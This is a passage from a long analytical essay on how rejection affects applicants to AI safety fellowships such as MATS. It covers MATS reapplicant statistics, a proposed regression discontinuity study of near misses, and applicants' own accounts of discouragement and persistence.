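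Slow resubmission could have other causes. A scientist who has lost heart, has no money to collect new data or has decided to move into industry would also take longer to try again and be more likely to stop. Yin and colleagues thought it unlikely that the unsuccessful group was simply putting more effort elsewhere, since the same pattern appeared in three activities with very different risks and levels of commitment.

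In the model, people also know how well each component scored. But an applicant who gets only a generic rejection email can't tell which components were strong, and might discard good work and keep the part that led to the rejection. Feedback on specific parts could therefore help someone improve even if it doesn't affect whether they reapply.

### What the studies can't say about lack of means

Sorting the main studies by the explanations they can rule out leaves an obvious gap:

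| Study | Could lack of means explain who stopped? | Could correct learning? | Could discouragement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buser and Yuan, laboratory | No, entry was free | Partly, but not the difference between men and women | Yes |
| Ellison and Swanson | Unlikely, since few students would find another test too costly | Unlikely, if students knew their scores | Yes |
| Piasenti and colleagues, with true ranks | No | No | Yes, among women |
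| Howell | Unlikely | Yes, and it fits best | Partly |
| Yin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The studies that isolate discouragement or learning do so by making it easy to try again. They show that people stop even when they could easily continue, but they don't measure how many people would have continued if they had had the means.

People who lose do miss out on resources. In Howell's data, narrowly winning a competition raised a venture's chance of later outside financing by about ten percentage points. Each extra $10,000 of prize money added about one point. Howell considers this effect small, but the average award was $73,000, so the money could add about seven points if the effect grows in proportion.

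There is little evidence from research grants on whether rejected people stop because they lack what they need to apply again, and it is mixed. In the Netherlands, most of the shortfall in applications after rejection was among people still in academia, who had at least some of what they needed to apply. But in Canada, bridge grants may have helped near misses to continue.

For fellowship applicants, time could be as scarce as money. Someone who returns to a full-time job after a rejection may still want to do AI safety research but have no free evenings for the project that would strengthen their next application. In a program's records, they look the same as someone who has lost interest.

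## What AI safety programs' own records show

A program's application records can show who reapplied and how they did, but not why others stopped applying. The most detailed public figures come from the May 2026 analysis of MATS's application data. About a quarter of the applicants in summer 2026 had applied before, and mentors wanted them far more often than they wanted first-time applicants.

### Where the MATS figures come from

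The analysis has no named author and is on a separate website from MATS's main one. Its 31 short write-ups cover five rounds and are based on anonymised records. The methods notes mention a CLAUDE.md file, which programmers use to give standing instructions to Anthropic's coding assistant, so an AI system probably did much of the work. MATS also lists the errors made during the analysis. One bug would have emptied the columns showing which applicants the streams had ranked, without any warning, but checks before the main run caught it.

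*Summer 2026*, a page on MATS's main site, gives the same size for the round (120 fellows and 100 mentors) but has no figures on returning applicants. The analysis is probably genuine, because it contains details that only someone with MATS's internal records would have and makes recommendations for the next round. But MATS doesn't seem to have confirmed the results publicly, so they deserve slightly less trust than results in a signed report.

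### How returning applicants did

MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* compares 567 people who said they had applied in an earlier round with 1,633 who said they hadn't. Its introduction gives the first figure as 569 and doesn't explain the difference. The main measure is whether at least one stream ranked the applicant. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* treats this as a better measure than the number of offers, because that number depends on how many places there are.

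| | Returning applicants ranked | First-time applicants ranked | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who applied | 86 of 567 (15.2%) | 102 of 1,633 (6.2%) | 2.4 | 8.9 points |
| Final stage, empirical track | 72 of 278 (25.9%) | 75 of 513 (14.6%) | 1.8 | 11.3 points |

People who had applied to MATS before made up 26% of the pool and 46% of the applicants whom a stream ranked, meaning those whom mentors wanted. Most of that 46% had presumably been rejected before. The application form records only whether someone has applied before, so a few may have won a place earlier and been unable to take it.

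The table doesn't really support MATS's conclusion that the gap "narrows substantially" at the final stage and that most of it arises earlier. The ratio falls only from 2.4 to 1.8, and the gap widens in percentage points.

Returning applicants' lead can also be split into two steps. Of all returning applicants, 49% reached the final stage of the empirical track, compared with 31% of first-time applicants, a ratio of about 1.6. Among those who got that far, streams ranked returning applicants 1.8 times as often as first-time applicants. The mentors' decisions therefore added at least as much to the lead as everything before them. Some of the 1.6 ratio may not reflect selection, because returning applicants may have chosen the empirical track more often.

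At the final stage, mentors were almost twice as likely to want a returning applicant as a first-time one, although the two groups had similar composite scores. Returning applicants averaged 2.51 on a scale from 0 to 4, and first-time applicants averaged 2.44. That difference looks far too small to explain the mentors' preference, so they were probably responding to something the score leaves out, which may be references. MATS found that a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation predicted selection better than any other type of reference, and a person who has spent another year around the field is more likely to have one.

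The confidence intervals for the final-stage comparison don't account for uncertainty about how many people reached that stage. The comparison includes 791 people, whom MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* defines as everyone on the empirical track who submitted a list of streams. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts only 638, based on the furthest stage on each person's record. Both counts include 147 ranked people, so the 153 people missing from the smaller count apparently all went unranked. If they were spread evenly between the two groups, leaving them out wouldn't change the ratio. If they were all first-time applicants, leaving them out would lower the ratio to about 1.2. An even spread is more likely, but nobody can check without the underlying records.

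### Why they might have done better

Streams ranked 15.2% of returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. If strong and weak applicants were equally likely to return after a rejection, the returning group would do slightly worse, because the program had already admitted some of the strongest people. In the earlier two-group model, suppose that streams rank 20% of strong applicants and 2% of weak ones, and that everyone ranked gets in. About 23% of first-time applicants must then be strong to match the 6.2% rate. Streams would rank 5.6% of returning applicants under these assumptions, so something else raised the actual rate a lot.

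Self-selection could explain the lead, since people who got an interview last time know they came close and may be more likely to reapply than people rejected at the first screen. In the model, if strong applicants were three times as likely to return as weak ones, streams would rank 9.7% of returning applicants. Self-selection alone would produce 15.2% only if strong applicants were about 11 times as likely to return. The exact numbers depend on the model's invented rates, but self-selection would probably have to be very strong to explain the whole lead.

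Returning applicants may also have improved. Six months or a year is long enough to finish a paper, take a course or do a part-time project with a mentor. The final-stage results fit this explanation fairly well, but they would also fit if mentors recognised qualities that these applicants already had when they first applied.

Familiarity with the application may also have helped returning applicants. In earlier rounds people applied to the streams directly, so returning applicants had practised the part that mentors read, and they could have learned which streams suited them. They had no experience of the central review, which was new in summer 2026.

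A less obvious explanation is that the first-time applicants were unusually weak. The shorter initial form probably attracted people who would not have bothered with the old one, whereas most returning applicants had completed a longer form at least once. In MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the share of applicants with a doctorate falls from 28% in the previous round to 8% in summer 2026. But the 2026 percentages add up to only 75%, so missing data could explain much of that fall. If new applicants were weaker, this would matter most in the full pool and less at the final stage, after screening by composite score had removed most of the weak ones.

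The published data can't separate these explanations, because the form recorded only a yes or no, and not when people had last applied or how far they had got. Fuller records could, since each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | First applications of those who returned, compared with those who didn't | What changed the second time |
|---|---|---|
| Self-selection | Stronger | Little |
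| Improvement | Similar | New work, skills or references |
| Familiarity with the application | Similar | Better answers about much the same experience |

A rise in reapplicants' scores between rounds would overstate how much they had improved. Some people are rejected because a reviewer happened to score them too low, and their next score will tend to be higher even if they haven't changed.

The records needed to study reapplication may already exist. MATS recommends recording when returning applicants last applied and what happened to them. Its winter 2027 form lets people from earlier 2026 rounds sign in and reuse their answers, so MATS can link at least those applications. Older scores aren't comparable because they came from a different review process. But MATS used a language model for grading in 2026, so it could run the same rubrics on old applications at little cost.

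### How many rejected applicants come back

The same figures give a rough return rate of about 12%, which is 567 divided by the 4,812 completed applications MATS received over the four rounds before summer 2026.

That figure is too high to the extent that some of the 567 last applied before those four rounds or had already won a place. It is too low because 4,812 counts applications, so someone who applied in three of the rounds is counted three times, and because that total includes the people MATS accepted, who had no reason to apply again.

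A much bigger problem is that the 567 people are only those who reapplied in one round, while most of those rejected over the previous two years had several chances to reapply. Someone who was rejected in summer 2024, reapplied that winter and then gave up isn't among the 567.

Dividing one round's returning applicants by the applications from several rounds understates the return rate. Suppose a program gets 1,200 applications every round and accepts 7% of them, and half of the people it rejects eventually apply again, some in the next round and some later. Each round will then include about 560 returning applicants. Dividing 560 by the 4,800 applications from four rounds gives 12%, even though the true return rate is 50%.

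MATS's numbers are very close to that example, since its four earlier rounds averaged 1,203 applications. But the summer 2026 round was unusual. It drew 70% more applications than the one before, and its shorter form may have led people to reapply who otherwise wouldn't have. If the number of returning applicants also grew by 70%, a normal round would have had about 330 of them, and the return rate would be about 30%.

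The true rate is therefore probably between 30% and 50%, and 12% is almost certainly too low. Even at 50%, only a third of strong applicants ever got in under the simple model. Some of the people who never returned to MATS will have found a job or another fellowship, and for them not reapplying is a good outcome. These data don't show how many of the others were near misses.

MATS encourages rejected applicants to reapply. It says that an earlier application doesn't count against anyone and that it routinely accepts people who have applied many times. It gives no figures for these repeat applicants, but the ranking data make the claim easy to believe.

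### What programs publish about the people they reject

MATS's data end at the selection decision, so they can't show whether a narrow rejection changes a career. That would require following rejected applicants afterwards, and no AI safety program seems to have published such a follow-up. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters examined what 17 programs publish about their own impact. She is an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety and has no stake in any of the programs. She used AI to search their pages and checked every figure herself.

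| What the program publishes | Programs, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Any comparison group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its results | 2 |
| Caveats next to its main figure | 2 |

The audit's list of 17 programs includes MATS, SPAR, ERA, Astra and MARS. It counts Kairos separately from SPAR, which Kairos runs, so the programs aren't all separate organisations. The audit can't show what programs or funders know privately. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, replied that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never made the investigations public.

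MATS says that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI safety, but nobody has published the equivalent figure for the near misses of any program. Without that comparison, the published figures are hard to interpret. If 65% of MATS's near misses also work in the field, a place at MATS makes little difference to whether a borderline applicant ends up there, but if only 20% do, the difference is large.

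Programs mostly survey participants instead. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, and 72 (46%) replied. Of these, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This is weak evidence, partly because "possibly" and "probably" mean quite different things and partly because nobody can observe what the alumni would have done without MATS. Another survey in 2025 had 123 respondents, but MATS warns that it leans towards engaged and successful alumni and suggests treating its results as an upper limit.

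Thomas-Walters was most struck by another result from the 2024 survey, in which 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. She argues that people this motivated were the most likely to enter the field anyway, so the program may be measuring how well it selects people rather than how much it helps them. That could be right, but someone might be willing to come unpaid because they can't get good mentoring elsewhere, in which case the program would matter a lot to them.

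AI Safety Camp, which runs part-time research projects, is the only one of the 17 to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The assessors, Holton and Yagudin, disclosed that the directors of the firm they worked for had attended the camp. They warned that people who became more involved in AI safety after the camp might have done so without it, because the camp draws on people who are already interested.

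### A study that could use existing records

Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity study, the method used in the Dutch and American grant studies. A researcher would take the applicants just above and just below a program's cutoff and look up whether they were working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. Publications would be a second measure. The study would need no new applicants or survey, because programs already have their applicants' names and scores, and most of the information on jobs and publications is public, on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings.

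Such a study would estimate how getting a place affects a borderline applicant. It would also show, for the first time, what share of near misses end up in the field, which would be useful to know even if the comparison with fellows were too imprecise to use.

The result would depend on who did the analysis and how. One commenter pointed out that a program could run the study itself and share the data only if it liked the answer. To prevent this, the researcher could publish the outcome measures and planned analysis before anyone looked up people's careers. The people judging whether a job counts as AI safety work also shouldn't know who had been a fellow. Fellows tend to list the fellowship on their profiles, so someone else would have to remove it first.

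The study would not show whether an employer who hired a fellow would otherwise have found someone equally good. Thomas-Walters acknowledges this and suggests asking hiring managers, when they make a hire, who else they considered and what they would have done if that candidate hadn't applied.

### Urgency and the mentors' choice

In the replies to Thomas-Walters, another commenter suggested a different design, in which MATS would choose at random among its best applicants for one round and follow both those accepted and those rejected for several years. Kidd objected that the world may have only a few years before AI reaches human level, so every cohort matters, and slightly worse fellows would waste the best mentors' time. He also said that MATS couldn't impose a random choice because mentors are volunteers who decide whom to take, and good mentors are much rarer than good fellows.

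Those are reasonable arguments against a lottery, but they don't apply to looking up what happened to people mentors have already accepted or rejected. Thomas-Walters replied that urgency is a reason to prefer her design, since nobody would have to take a fellow they hadn't chosen.

Kidd's other concern was that MATS's most important results, such as new organisations, take six to 18 months to appear. That would delay the results of a trial starting now, but more than 18 months have already passed for people who applied to the summer 2024 round.

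He also said that MATS mainly aims to get people into the field faster, and doesn't claim they would never have entered it otherwise. If near misses enter the field a year later than fellows, the study could find little difference between the groups at 18 months and miss most of the benefit. Thomas-Walters suggested comparing how long each group took to get a first job in the field, which would capture both people who entered later and people who never did.

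### The few exceptional fellows

A commenter who has rated hundreds of candidates for AI safety training, including for ML4Good's short bootcamps, thinks that the best three people in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and that the program exists mostly for them. Comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff would leave those three out, since nobody equally good was rejected.

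Thomas-Walters replied that exceptional people are also the most likely to get into the field on their own. They may achieve the most while the program changes little for them, so its effect could be largest near the cutoff. She accepts that her study would measure the effect only near the cutoff. The result would help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but it couldn't settle whether the program should exist.

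Both sides are guessing about how much the best fellows gain. An outstanding fellow might have found a job without the fellowship, or might have become outstanding through a year with the right mentor. This uncertainty matters less for rejected applicants, because the study would cover the people who just missed out.

The commenter also said that no one rated in the bottom tenth of those admitted had later surprised the program by doing very well. Thomas-Walters cites some contrary evidence from LawrenceC, who collected one senior researcher's early and later ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The two who turned out strongest had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". If early ratings are that unreliable, some exceptional people will be among the near misses. But these ratings are one researcher's judgement, and two cases can't show how often exceptional people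 are underrated early on.

### Scores without a clear cutoff

Another commenter, who hires technical staff in industry, warned that panel members can use the same label for different qualities without noticing. Their own hiring round had failed for this reason, because the final score hid the disagreement. They suggested that programs run two quick checks: compare the scores different reviewers gave the same application, and ask recent reviewers to write down separately what they had been looking for.

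A regression discontinuity can tolerate noise because it relies on luck near the cutoff. But it also needs a cutoff that determines who gets in, and MATS doesn't fit that requirement well.

The composite score has a cutoff, but applicants just above it were almost as certain to be rejected as those just below it. Streams ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who reached the final stage of the empirical track by meeting the cutoff. Comparing applicants on either side of it therefore wouldn't reveal much about the effect of being a fellow. The cutoff also wasn't strict, since MATS let 118 people with scores below it into the final stage, and streams ranked 11% of them.

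The mentors' own rankings would work better. A researcher could compare the last person each stream accepted with the first person on its waitlist, much as Bol and colleagues did in the Netherlands. The final matching process also uses applicants' preferences, which would make the cutoff a little less clear. The comparison would be easier in programs that score everyone on one scale and admit the highest scorers.

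The ML4Good commenter said that some programs have no fixed number of places and accept everyone who meets a set standard, so 15 people get in because 15 were good enough. Some applicants would still fall just below the standard, and the commenter supported tracking them.

### Consent

Applicants gave programs their details for admissions decisions. To use those details in a study of applicants' careers, Thomas-Walters says, programs would need either new consent or a documented legitimate-interests assessment, in which an organisation explains why its reason for using the data outweighs the effect on the people concerned. The researcher would work without names wherever possible and report nothing about individuals. Thomas-Walters recommends that future application forms include a checkbox for research use.

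Asking past applicants for consent now could distort the result. People who have left the field have less reason to answer an email from a program that rejected them. People who stayed would be overrepresented among the near misses who agreed, and rejection would look less harmful than it was. The checkbox avoids much of this bias because applicants fill it in before they know the outcome, but it would take at least two years to produce results.

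### How many people the study would need

Small cohorts are the most serious practical obstacle. Suppose, with invented figures, that 55% of narrow wins and 40% of near misses work in AI safety after 18 months. The usual formula for comparing two shares is:

people per group = (1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and m is their average. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With shares of 55% and 40%, the study needs 173 people in each group.

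That is enough to compare the two groups' averages. A regression discontinuity needs more people because it compares the ends of two fitted lines, and the end of a line is much less certain than a group's average. If scores are spread evenly through the band, it needs four times as many people, or about 690 in each group.

MATS waitlisted 63 people in summer 2026. A study with 63 people in each group could reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 55% versus 30%. Three rounds of that size would provide 189 waitlisted people, which is enough for the simple comparison but far too few for the full method.

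Near misses who reapply make MATS's effect harder to measure. If a fifth of near misses got into a later round and benefited as much as the narrow wins did, the share of near misses working in the field would rise from 40% to 43%, and the simple comparison would need 271 people per group. Other near misses would join a different fellowship, so the study would compare MATS with an applicant's next best option, which for some people is nearly as good. Excluding these people would be worse, because they are probably some of the strongest near misses.

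Thomas-Walters therefore prefers to combine several programs, even though the result couldn't isolate any one program's effect. The small programs would add few people, since she gives 12 to 16 places for LASR Labs, a London research program, and 30 for ARENA. SPAR could add far more, since Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people in a single round, and each project's mentor has to choose between applicants. But SPAR is part-time and unpaid, so a place there may change a career less than one at MATS, and smaller effects take more people to detect.

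A study that is too small could also do harm if people misread it. A commenter who works at the Centre for Effective Altruism worried that a program might look useless just because 100 people were too few to show its effect. Reporting the range of effects that the data allow, such as "somewhere between 5 points worse and 30 points better", would make that mistake less likely.

### Whether anyone has followed up since

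After reading the audit, ML4Good, which wasn't among the 17 programs, published an impact assessment it had written earlier for a funding application. ML4Good had chosen its outcome measures before surveying its alumni, and the assessment includes the survey's response rate, the cost per outcome and some caveats. It doesn't compare alumni with rejected applicants, but ML4Good said it would aim to follow up rejected applicants for its next cohort.

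As of early December 2026, neither ML4Good nor any of the 17 programs appears to have published such a follow-up. This is unsurprising for ML4Good, whose latest applicants have had only a few months to find work.

ML4Good may have another useful comparison group. Its *Autumn '26 Re-application* form is for people who passed selection for an earlier bootcamp but couldn't attend. Because they met the same standard as the participants, comparing the two groups would control for ability better than most alternatives, and it wouldn't need a cutoff. However, their reasons for not attending, such as a demanding job, could also affect their careers.

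Kairos plans a database called Talent Commons, which could make a joint study easier by sharing information about program participants and job applicants who agree to be included. An advertisement on the effective altruism *Opportunities Board* is for a contract engineer to build a database of this kind, connecting organisations such as MATS, the Horizon Fellowship and the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Talent Commons could show when someone MATS rejected joins another program or gets a job. But it will be much less useful for studying rejection if the people who leave the field never sign up.

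## What rejected applicants say about discouragement and persistence

AI safety programs don't publish follow-ups of the people they reject, so the main public evidence on how rejection feels comes from applicants who decided to write about it. Their accounts can show how discouragement works in individual cases, but not how common it is.

### Twenty applications without an offer

The most influential account comes from effective altruism rather than AI safety. In February 2019, an applicant published *After one year of applying for EA jobs* under a pseudonym. The applicant had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed papers. In 12 months, they applied for 20 positions and received no offers. Employers and funders rejected 15 of the applications, one employer hired no one, one never replied, and the applicant withdrew from the other three. The hours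 the applicant listed add up to 298, or more than seven weeks of full-time work.

Several of the rejections were near misses. The applicant reached what seemed to be the final stage for five jobs, once after a two-day work trial. Employers usually gave feedback only after a final stage, and they mostly said that the applicant had been good enough to hire but someone else was better.

The rejections hurt because they clashed with what the applicant had heard before applying. Effective altruist organisations had often called themselves "talent constrained", which many people took to mean that they badly needed staff. After 20 applications, the message felt more like "when we said that we need people, we meant capable people. Not you", though the applicant added that nobody had literally said this.

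In the simple model from earlier, one rejection lowers the chance that an applicant is strong from 30% to 26%. An applicant who wrongly believed that strong applicants get in 80% of the time would lower their estimate to 8%. Telling people that a field is desperate for them therefore makes each rejection seem like much stronger evidence against them than it is.

The applicant kept going for a long time because they had expected the jobs to be easy to get, and reaching the later stages encouraged them to try again. These were also the vacancies they heard about. The alternatives, such as biosecurity work elsewhere or a master's in machine learning, meant searching an unfamiliar field or studying longer before contributing anything.

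Personal invitations to apply raised the applicant's hopes further. The applicant took the first ones to mean that they were halfway to a job, and a friend described one as nearly a job offer. The person who ran Open Philanthropy's 2018 hiring round for research analysts replied that its invitations were only lightly personalised, but that some recent hires probably wouldn't have applied without encouragement. Invitations can therefore bring in good candidates, but they can also make a later rejection harder to take. The applicant suggested saying how many people received the same invitation, which would reduce the disappointment.

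### How the post changed the discussion

The post quickly became one of the most upvoted in the history of the Effective Altruism Forum, and many of the replies told similar stories. One recent graduate wrote that more than 20 unsuccessful applications in seven months had worsened their depression and anxiety. They had begun to shed their identity as an effective altruist, "no doubt as a self-defence mechanism".

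Another commenter said that trying to get in had left them severely depressed for a year and a half. They thought the community was unusually meritocratic and that this made rejection worse, because a harsh judgement is easier to dismiss when it comes from someone you distrust. Piasenti and colleagues found something similar among men, who reacted much less to losing when they knew the contest had been unfair.

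The Open Philanthropy recruiter said the process was much less accurate than it looked. A high score on the work test was a fairly good sign, but the reviewers often had no idea whether someone with a middling or low score would have been good at the job. He thought the process probably rejected many people who would have done well.

Open Philanthropy had told applicants that one of its work tests usually took two to eight hours, but had set no time limit. One applicant had spent 16 hours on it and knew others who had spent eight, 16 and 24. Open Philanthropy then added a time limit to its draft instructions for the next round.

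The post won $500 in 2022, when Forum users voted on the most valuable writing from effective altruism's first ten years. *Results from the First Decade Review* quotes Ben West, an employer in the movement, who still heard people mention the post in conversations about hiring and thought it had influenced many hiring rounds. This is one employer's impression, and nobody seems to have compared hiring practices before and after it appeared.

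### Why these rejections can hurt more than others

Long runs of rejection are common in other careers too. Replies to the 2019 post pointed out that scientists looking for a professorship may apply for 50 or more jobs. Effective altruism and AI safety differ partly in what applicants think is at stake. Daystar Eld, who has worked as a therapist for people in effective altruism and the related rationalist community, argues in *The Cost of Rejection* (2021) that a rejection hurts more when it comes from people the applicant admires and hoped to join. An applicant who thinks a research group is doing the most important work in the world may find the group's opinion harder to dismiss than a bank's.

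Many applicants also have little experience of failure. *Rejected from all the "EA" Jobs you applied for?* (2025) describes people who are used to doing very well elsewhere and whose self-esteem suffers when they keep getting standard rejection emails. A reply to that post suggests that 30 rejections in a row is normal even in less competitive industries, and that perfectionism may be what sets these applicants apart. If so, better information about the odds would help some people, but not those who already know the odds and still feel they should have beaten them.

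### Accounts from AI safety

AI safety has since had the same conflict between urgent recruitment and scarce places. One person who had taken effective altruism's advice to work on AI safety applied to at least five fellowships, each with between six and 31 applicants per place. They asked the careers charity 80,000 Hours what it would tell people who felt disenchanted.

An undergraduate who had been interested in AI safety for about a year and had some research experience in machine learning security wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that they had been rejected from every fellowship and summer position they had applied for. They couldn't tell whether they lacked experience or were applying in the wrong way. One commenter asked which programs they meant and how far they had got, since nobody could say much without knowing that.

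Another reply came from someone who advised decision-makers at large technology organisations on AI safety and whose work politicians had cited in parliament twice in the previous year. The adviser had applied for every advertised AI safety fellowship and scholarship for at least five years and had never got one. They told the student to keep applying, to look outside effective altruism as well, and to accept that a fellowship might never come.

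The adviser's case shows that someone can work in the field without passing through its usual entry point. It is weaker evidence that the programs were wrong to reject the adviser, because most fellowships are for newcomers and may have good reason to turn down an established professional. The adviser also suggested that a perfect candidate can be at the wrong career stage. So although the student and the adviser had the same record of rejections, the student may not have been ready, while the adviser may have been too far into a career for a fellowship to make sense.

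*On failing to get EA jobs* (2024), by the pseudonymous Ávila, describes 18 rejections, mostly from AI safety programs and mostly in the first round. Under the earlier model, someone with 18 independent rejections would have only about a 1% chance of being strong. Two months later, in June, Ávila added about nine more rejections and three acceptances. Roughly one acceptance for every nine rejections is a reasonable result in a field where many programs take fewer than one applicant in 20. Anyone who read the post before the update would have seen an account of failure rather than persistence.

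A MATS fellow from the autumn 2026 round had similarly mixed results. Astra and OpenAI's own safety fellowship rejected them first, and then so did eight of the nine MATS streams they tried. The ninth, run by OpenAI's safety team, made an offer. The applicant had written research papers in mathematics and automated planning, but their CV showed no machine learning experience. They scored 435 out of 600 on a coding assessment, which seemed to be near the bottom of the scores other applicants were posting online. After several weeks without news, they assumed they had failed. They were then invited to a 25-minute interview, and the offer came within days.

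The fellow spent 35 to 40 hours on the process, more than half of it writing about 4,500 words for the nine streams. Eight streams rejected the fellow. The one that accepted them was among their top choices, so a shorter list would probably have included it. They advise choosing three to five streams and writing better answers.

### Sixty hours of applications

The blogger whom MATS rejected despite a perfect coding score recorded how long each of seven applications took. Most were for programs starting in 2026:

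| Program | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SPAR | 9 | Rejection, later reversed |
| MATS | 22 | Rejection after a work test |
| CHAI, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley | 3 | Still waiting |
| MARS | 4 | Rejection in the second round |
| Astra | 17.5 | Offer, accepted |
| ERA | 3.5 | Offer |
| LASR Labs | 4 | Withdrew before the final interview |

The applications took 63 hours in total, or about a week and a half of full-time work. The total is 61 hours if a two-hour coding test that MATS and Astra share is counted only once. The season was unusually good, with three offers, two rejections, one withdrawal and one application still pending.

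The time the blogger spent on an application had little to do with its result. ERA made an offer after three and a half hours of work, while MATS, which took the most time, rejected the blogger after 22. Some of the MATS work helped with other applications, because the blogger reused the answers. An applicant who judged each application only by its own result would have missed this and thought all 22 hours were wasted.

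The blogger also described administrative mistakes. Without the two mentors who questioned SPAR's rejection email, an applicant would probably have believed it and might have taken it as evidence against themselves. CHAI accidentally invited everyone to its second stage. An hour later it rejected those who hadn't got through, and a week later it sent them a second rejection. MARS sent a rejection email that let recipients see who else had been turned down.

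These are one applicant's descriptions, and the programs may have explanations for what happened. The blogger knew people who were quite upset by CHAI's emails. Believing for an hour that you have got through can make a rejection worse, even though the mistake doesn't change the outcome.

### What specific feedback did

Luisa Rodriguez's experience is the clearest case of a rejection that helped someone continue. In 2018, 80,000 Hours turned her down after a work trial, and she was so upset that she took a five-hour bus ride to stay with a friend. A few days later she reread the rejection email and noticed how much advice it contained. In it, 80,000 Hours said it was optimistic about her future in global priorities research, which compares the world's most important problems, and advised her to stay in that area and gain experience. It also said that a move to 80,000 Hours might make sense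 later.

She took a research job at Rethink Priorities. About a year and a half later, 80,000 Hours invited her to apply again and hired her in 2020. Two of her research posts, on nuclear winter and the collapse of civilisation, later won $1,000 in the same review in which the pseudonymous applicant won $500.

Unlike a standard rejection, the email separated this role from Rodriguez's wider prospects, named a direction and told her she could come back. She credits it with moving her research career forward, but says it is hard to know what would have happened otherwise. She already had a job offer from Rethink Priorities, and the later invitation may have mattered as much as the feedback. An employer is also more likely to encourage applicants it expects to do well, so a good career afterwards doesn't prove that the email caused it.

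Around the same time, Rodriguez dropped out of an Open Philanthropy hiring round because she was so afraid of the result. Open Philanthropy's records would show a withdrawal, just as they would if she had left for a better job.

Feedback can also help someone decide to stop pursuing a role. Another applicant asked Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to start charities, why it had turned her down. It replied that she hadn't been creative enough in the final interview, and that creativity was a core skill for founding a charity. She gave up the idea of founding one, felt relieved, and thinks she found a job sooner as a result. If success meant reapplying, only the first case would qualify, but both women thought the feedback had helped them.

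Applicants can't always act on specific feedback. A commenter on *Stop applying and get to work* had applied to a program that teaches machine learning for AI safety. In its rejection letter, the program pointed out how little code they had published and suggested that they complete some AI safety projects. The applicant couldn't do those projects without the skills they had hoped to learn from the program.

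Applicants who get no explanation have to guess why they were rejected. One person MATS had rejected in earlier rounds wondered whether they should have applied to more mentors. After going through interviews in a later round, they decided the bigger problem had been that their application lacked exciting AI safety research. If so, sending the old application to more mentors would mostly have led to more rejections.

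### Working without a place

Some rejected applicants keep working on AI safety but stop treating a fellowship as the way into the field. Before writing *Stop applying and get to work* (2025), Pauliina had spent about seven months mostly applying for AI safety jobs and fellowships. Pauliina found this discouraging and came to think that applying rewarded looking competent over being competent. Pauliina's alternative was to choose a risk, find the people already working on it, and offer them specific help for free.

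Supporters gave two examples of volunteers who had done well. One helped with an AI safety information site and now works at Redwood Research, an AI safety lab. Another volunteered for a group of AI safety websites, and the owner later handed the whole organisation over to that volunteer. Nobody counted the volunteers who worked for months without getting anything similar. One commenter had worked full-time to reduce AI risk for five years without a salary and had used up most of their savings. They didn't regret it, but most people couldn't go that long without a salary.

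The objections were mostly about money. A commenter had seen people feel pressure to leave jobs or degrees to prove their commitment, even when leaving would have put their families in financial trouble. Pauliina replied that applying is also unpaid, so the same hours might as well go into a project. That is a good argument for someone who would otherwise spend 60 hours on forms, but it doesn't justify giving up a salary. Other commenters suggested four to eight hours a week alongside a job.

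Applying and doing research can also overlap. Another applicant, rejected by almost every program they had tried, kept working on an idea from a SPAR mentor's work test, although the mentor hadn't chosen them. The project became a workshop paper at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. Reading for a MARS application led to a second workshop paper, and they are still applying. A work test that involves real research can leave a rejected applicant with something useful, which a timed coding exercise rarely does.

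One job seeker who kept applying worried that they were never the best candidate and would eventually get hired only because selection is noisy and they had applied to enough places. This felt to them like deceiving organisations they believed in. They reasoned in response that noise also means the best applicant often gets rejected, and that they would sometimes have been that applicant.

### A survey of job seekers

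One researcher collected accounts more systematically. In August and September 2023 she surveyed people looking for jobs connected with effective altruism, through two Slack workspaces, a Discord server and a LinkedIn group. She received 91 responses and then interviewed 19 people for about 15 minutes each. She took notes by hand and grouped the answers into themes without starting from a fixed list. She had applied for 17 roles in the movement herself, with 15 rejections and two withdrawals.

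Of the 84 people who described how they felt about their search, 75 (89%) mentioned negative feelings such as stress, frustration or hopelessness. Only five mentioned positive ones. These figures don't measure how often rejection discourages applicants. The question was about looking for work in general, which can be miserable for other reasons, and there was no comparison group of people looking for ordinary jobs. The survey also reached only people who were still looking, so it left out those who had found work or given up.

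Many interviewees said the worst part was not knowing why they had failed, particularly after hours of work tests. Some couldn't tell whether one weakness had caused every rejection or each had a different cause. Employers who gave feedback mostly offered praise. The researcher later commented that people tended to feel slightly hostile to employers who didn't reply or sent a standard email, but appreciated a personal reply even when they learned little from it.

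The interviews also provide some evidence on lack of means, which the experiments on competition couldn't measure. Several people were running out of savings, and one had no reliable computer or internet at home and could apply only from work. Others couldn't move to Britain or the United States, where many of the jobs were. An encouraging email would not have helped any of these people much.

A commenter on the 2019 post had more money. They spent at least 220 hours on changing careers in 2018 and ended up in a research program at Oxford. They pointed out that they had started with more than $10,000 in savings and could have moved back in with their parents. They thought the field was losing people who had neither savings nor parents they could live with.

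The study covered every cause that effective altruists work on, not just AI safety. The researcher didn't record gender, ethnicity or nationality, which she later called a mistake. The study therefore can't show whether women reacted differently from men, as they did in several of the experiments.

### Who writes and who stays silent

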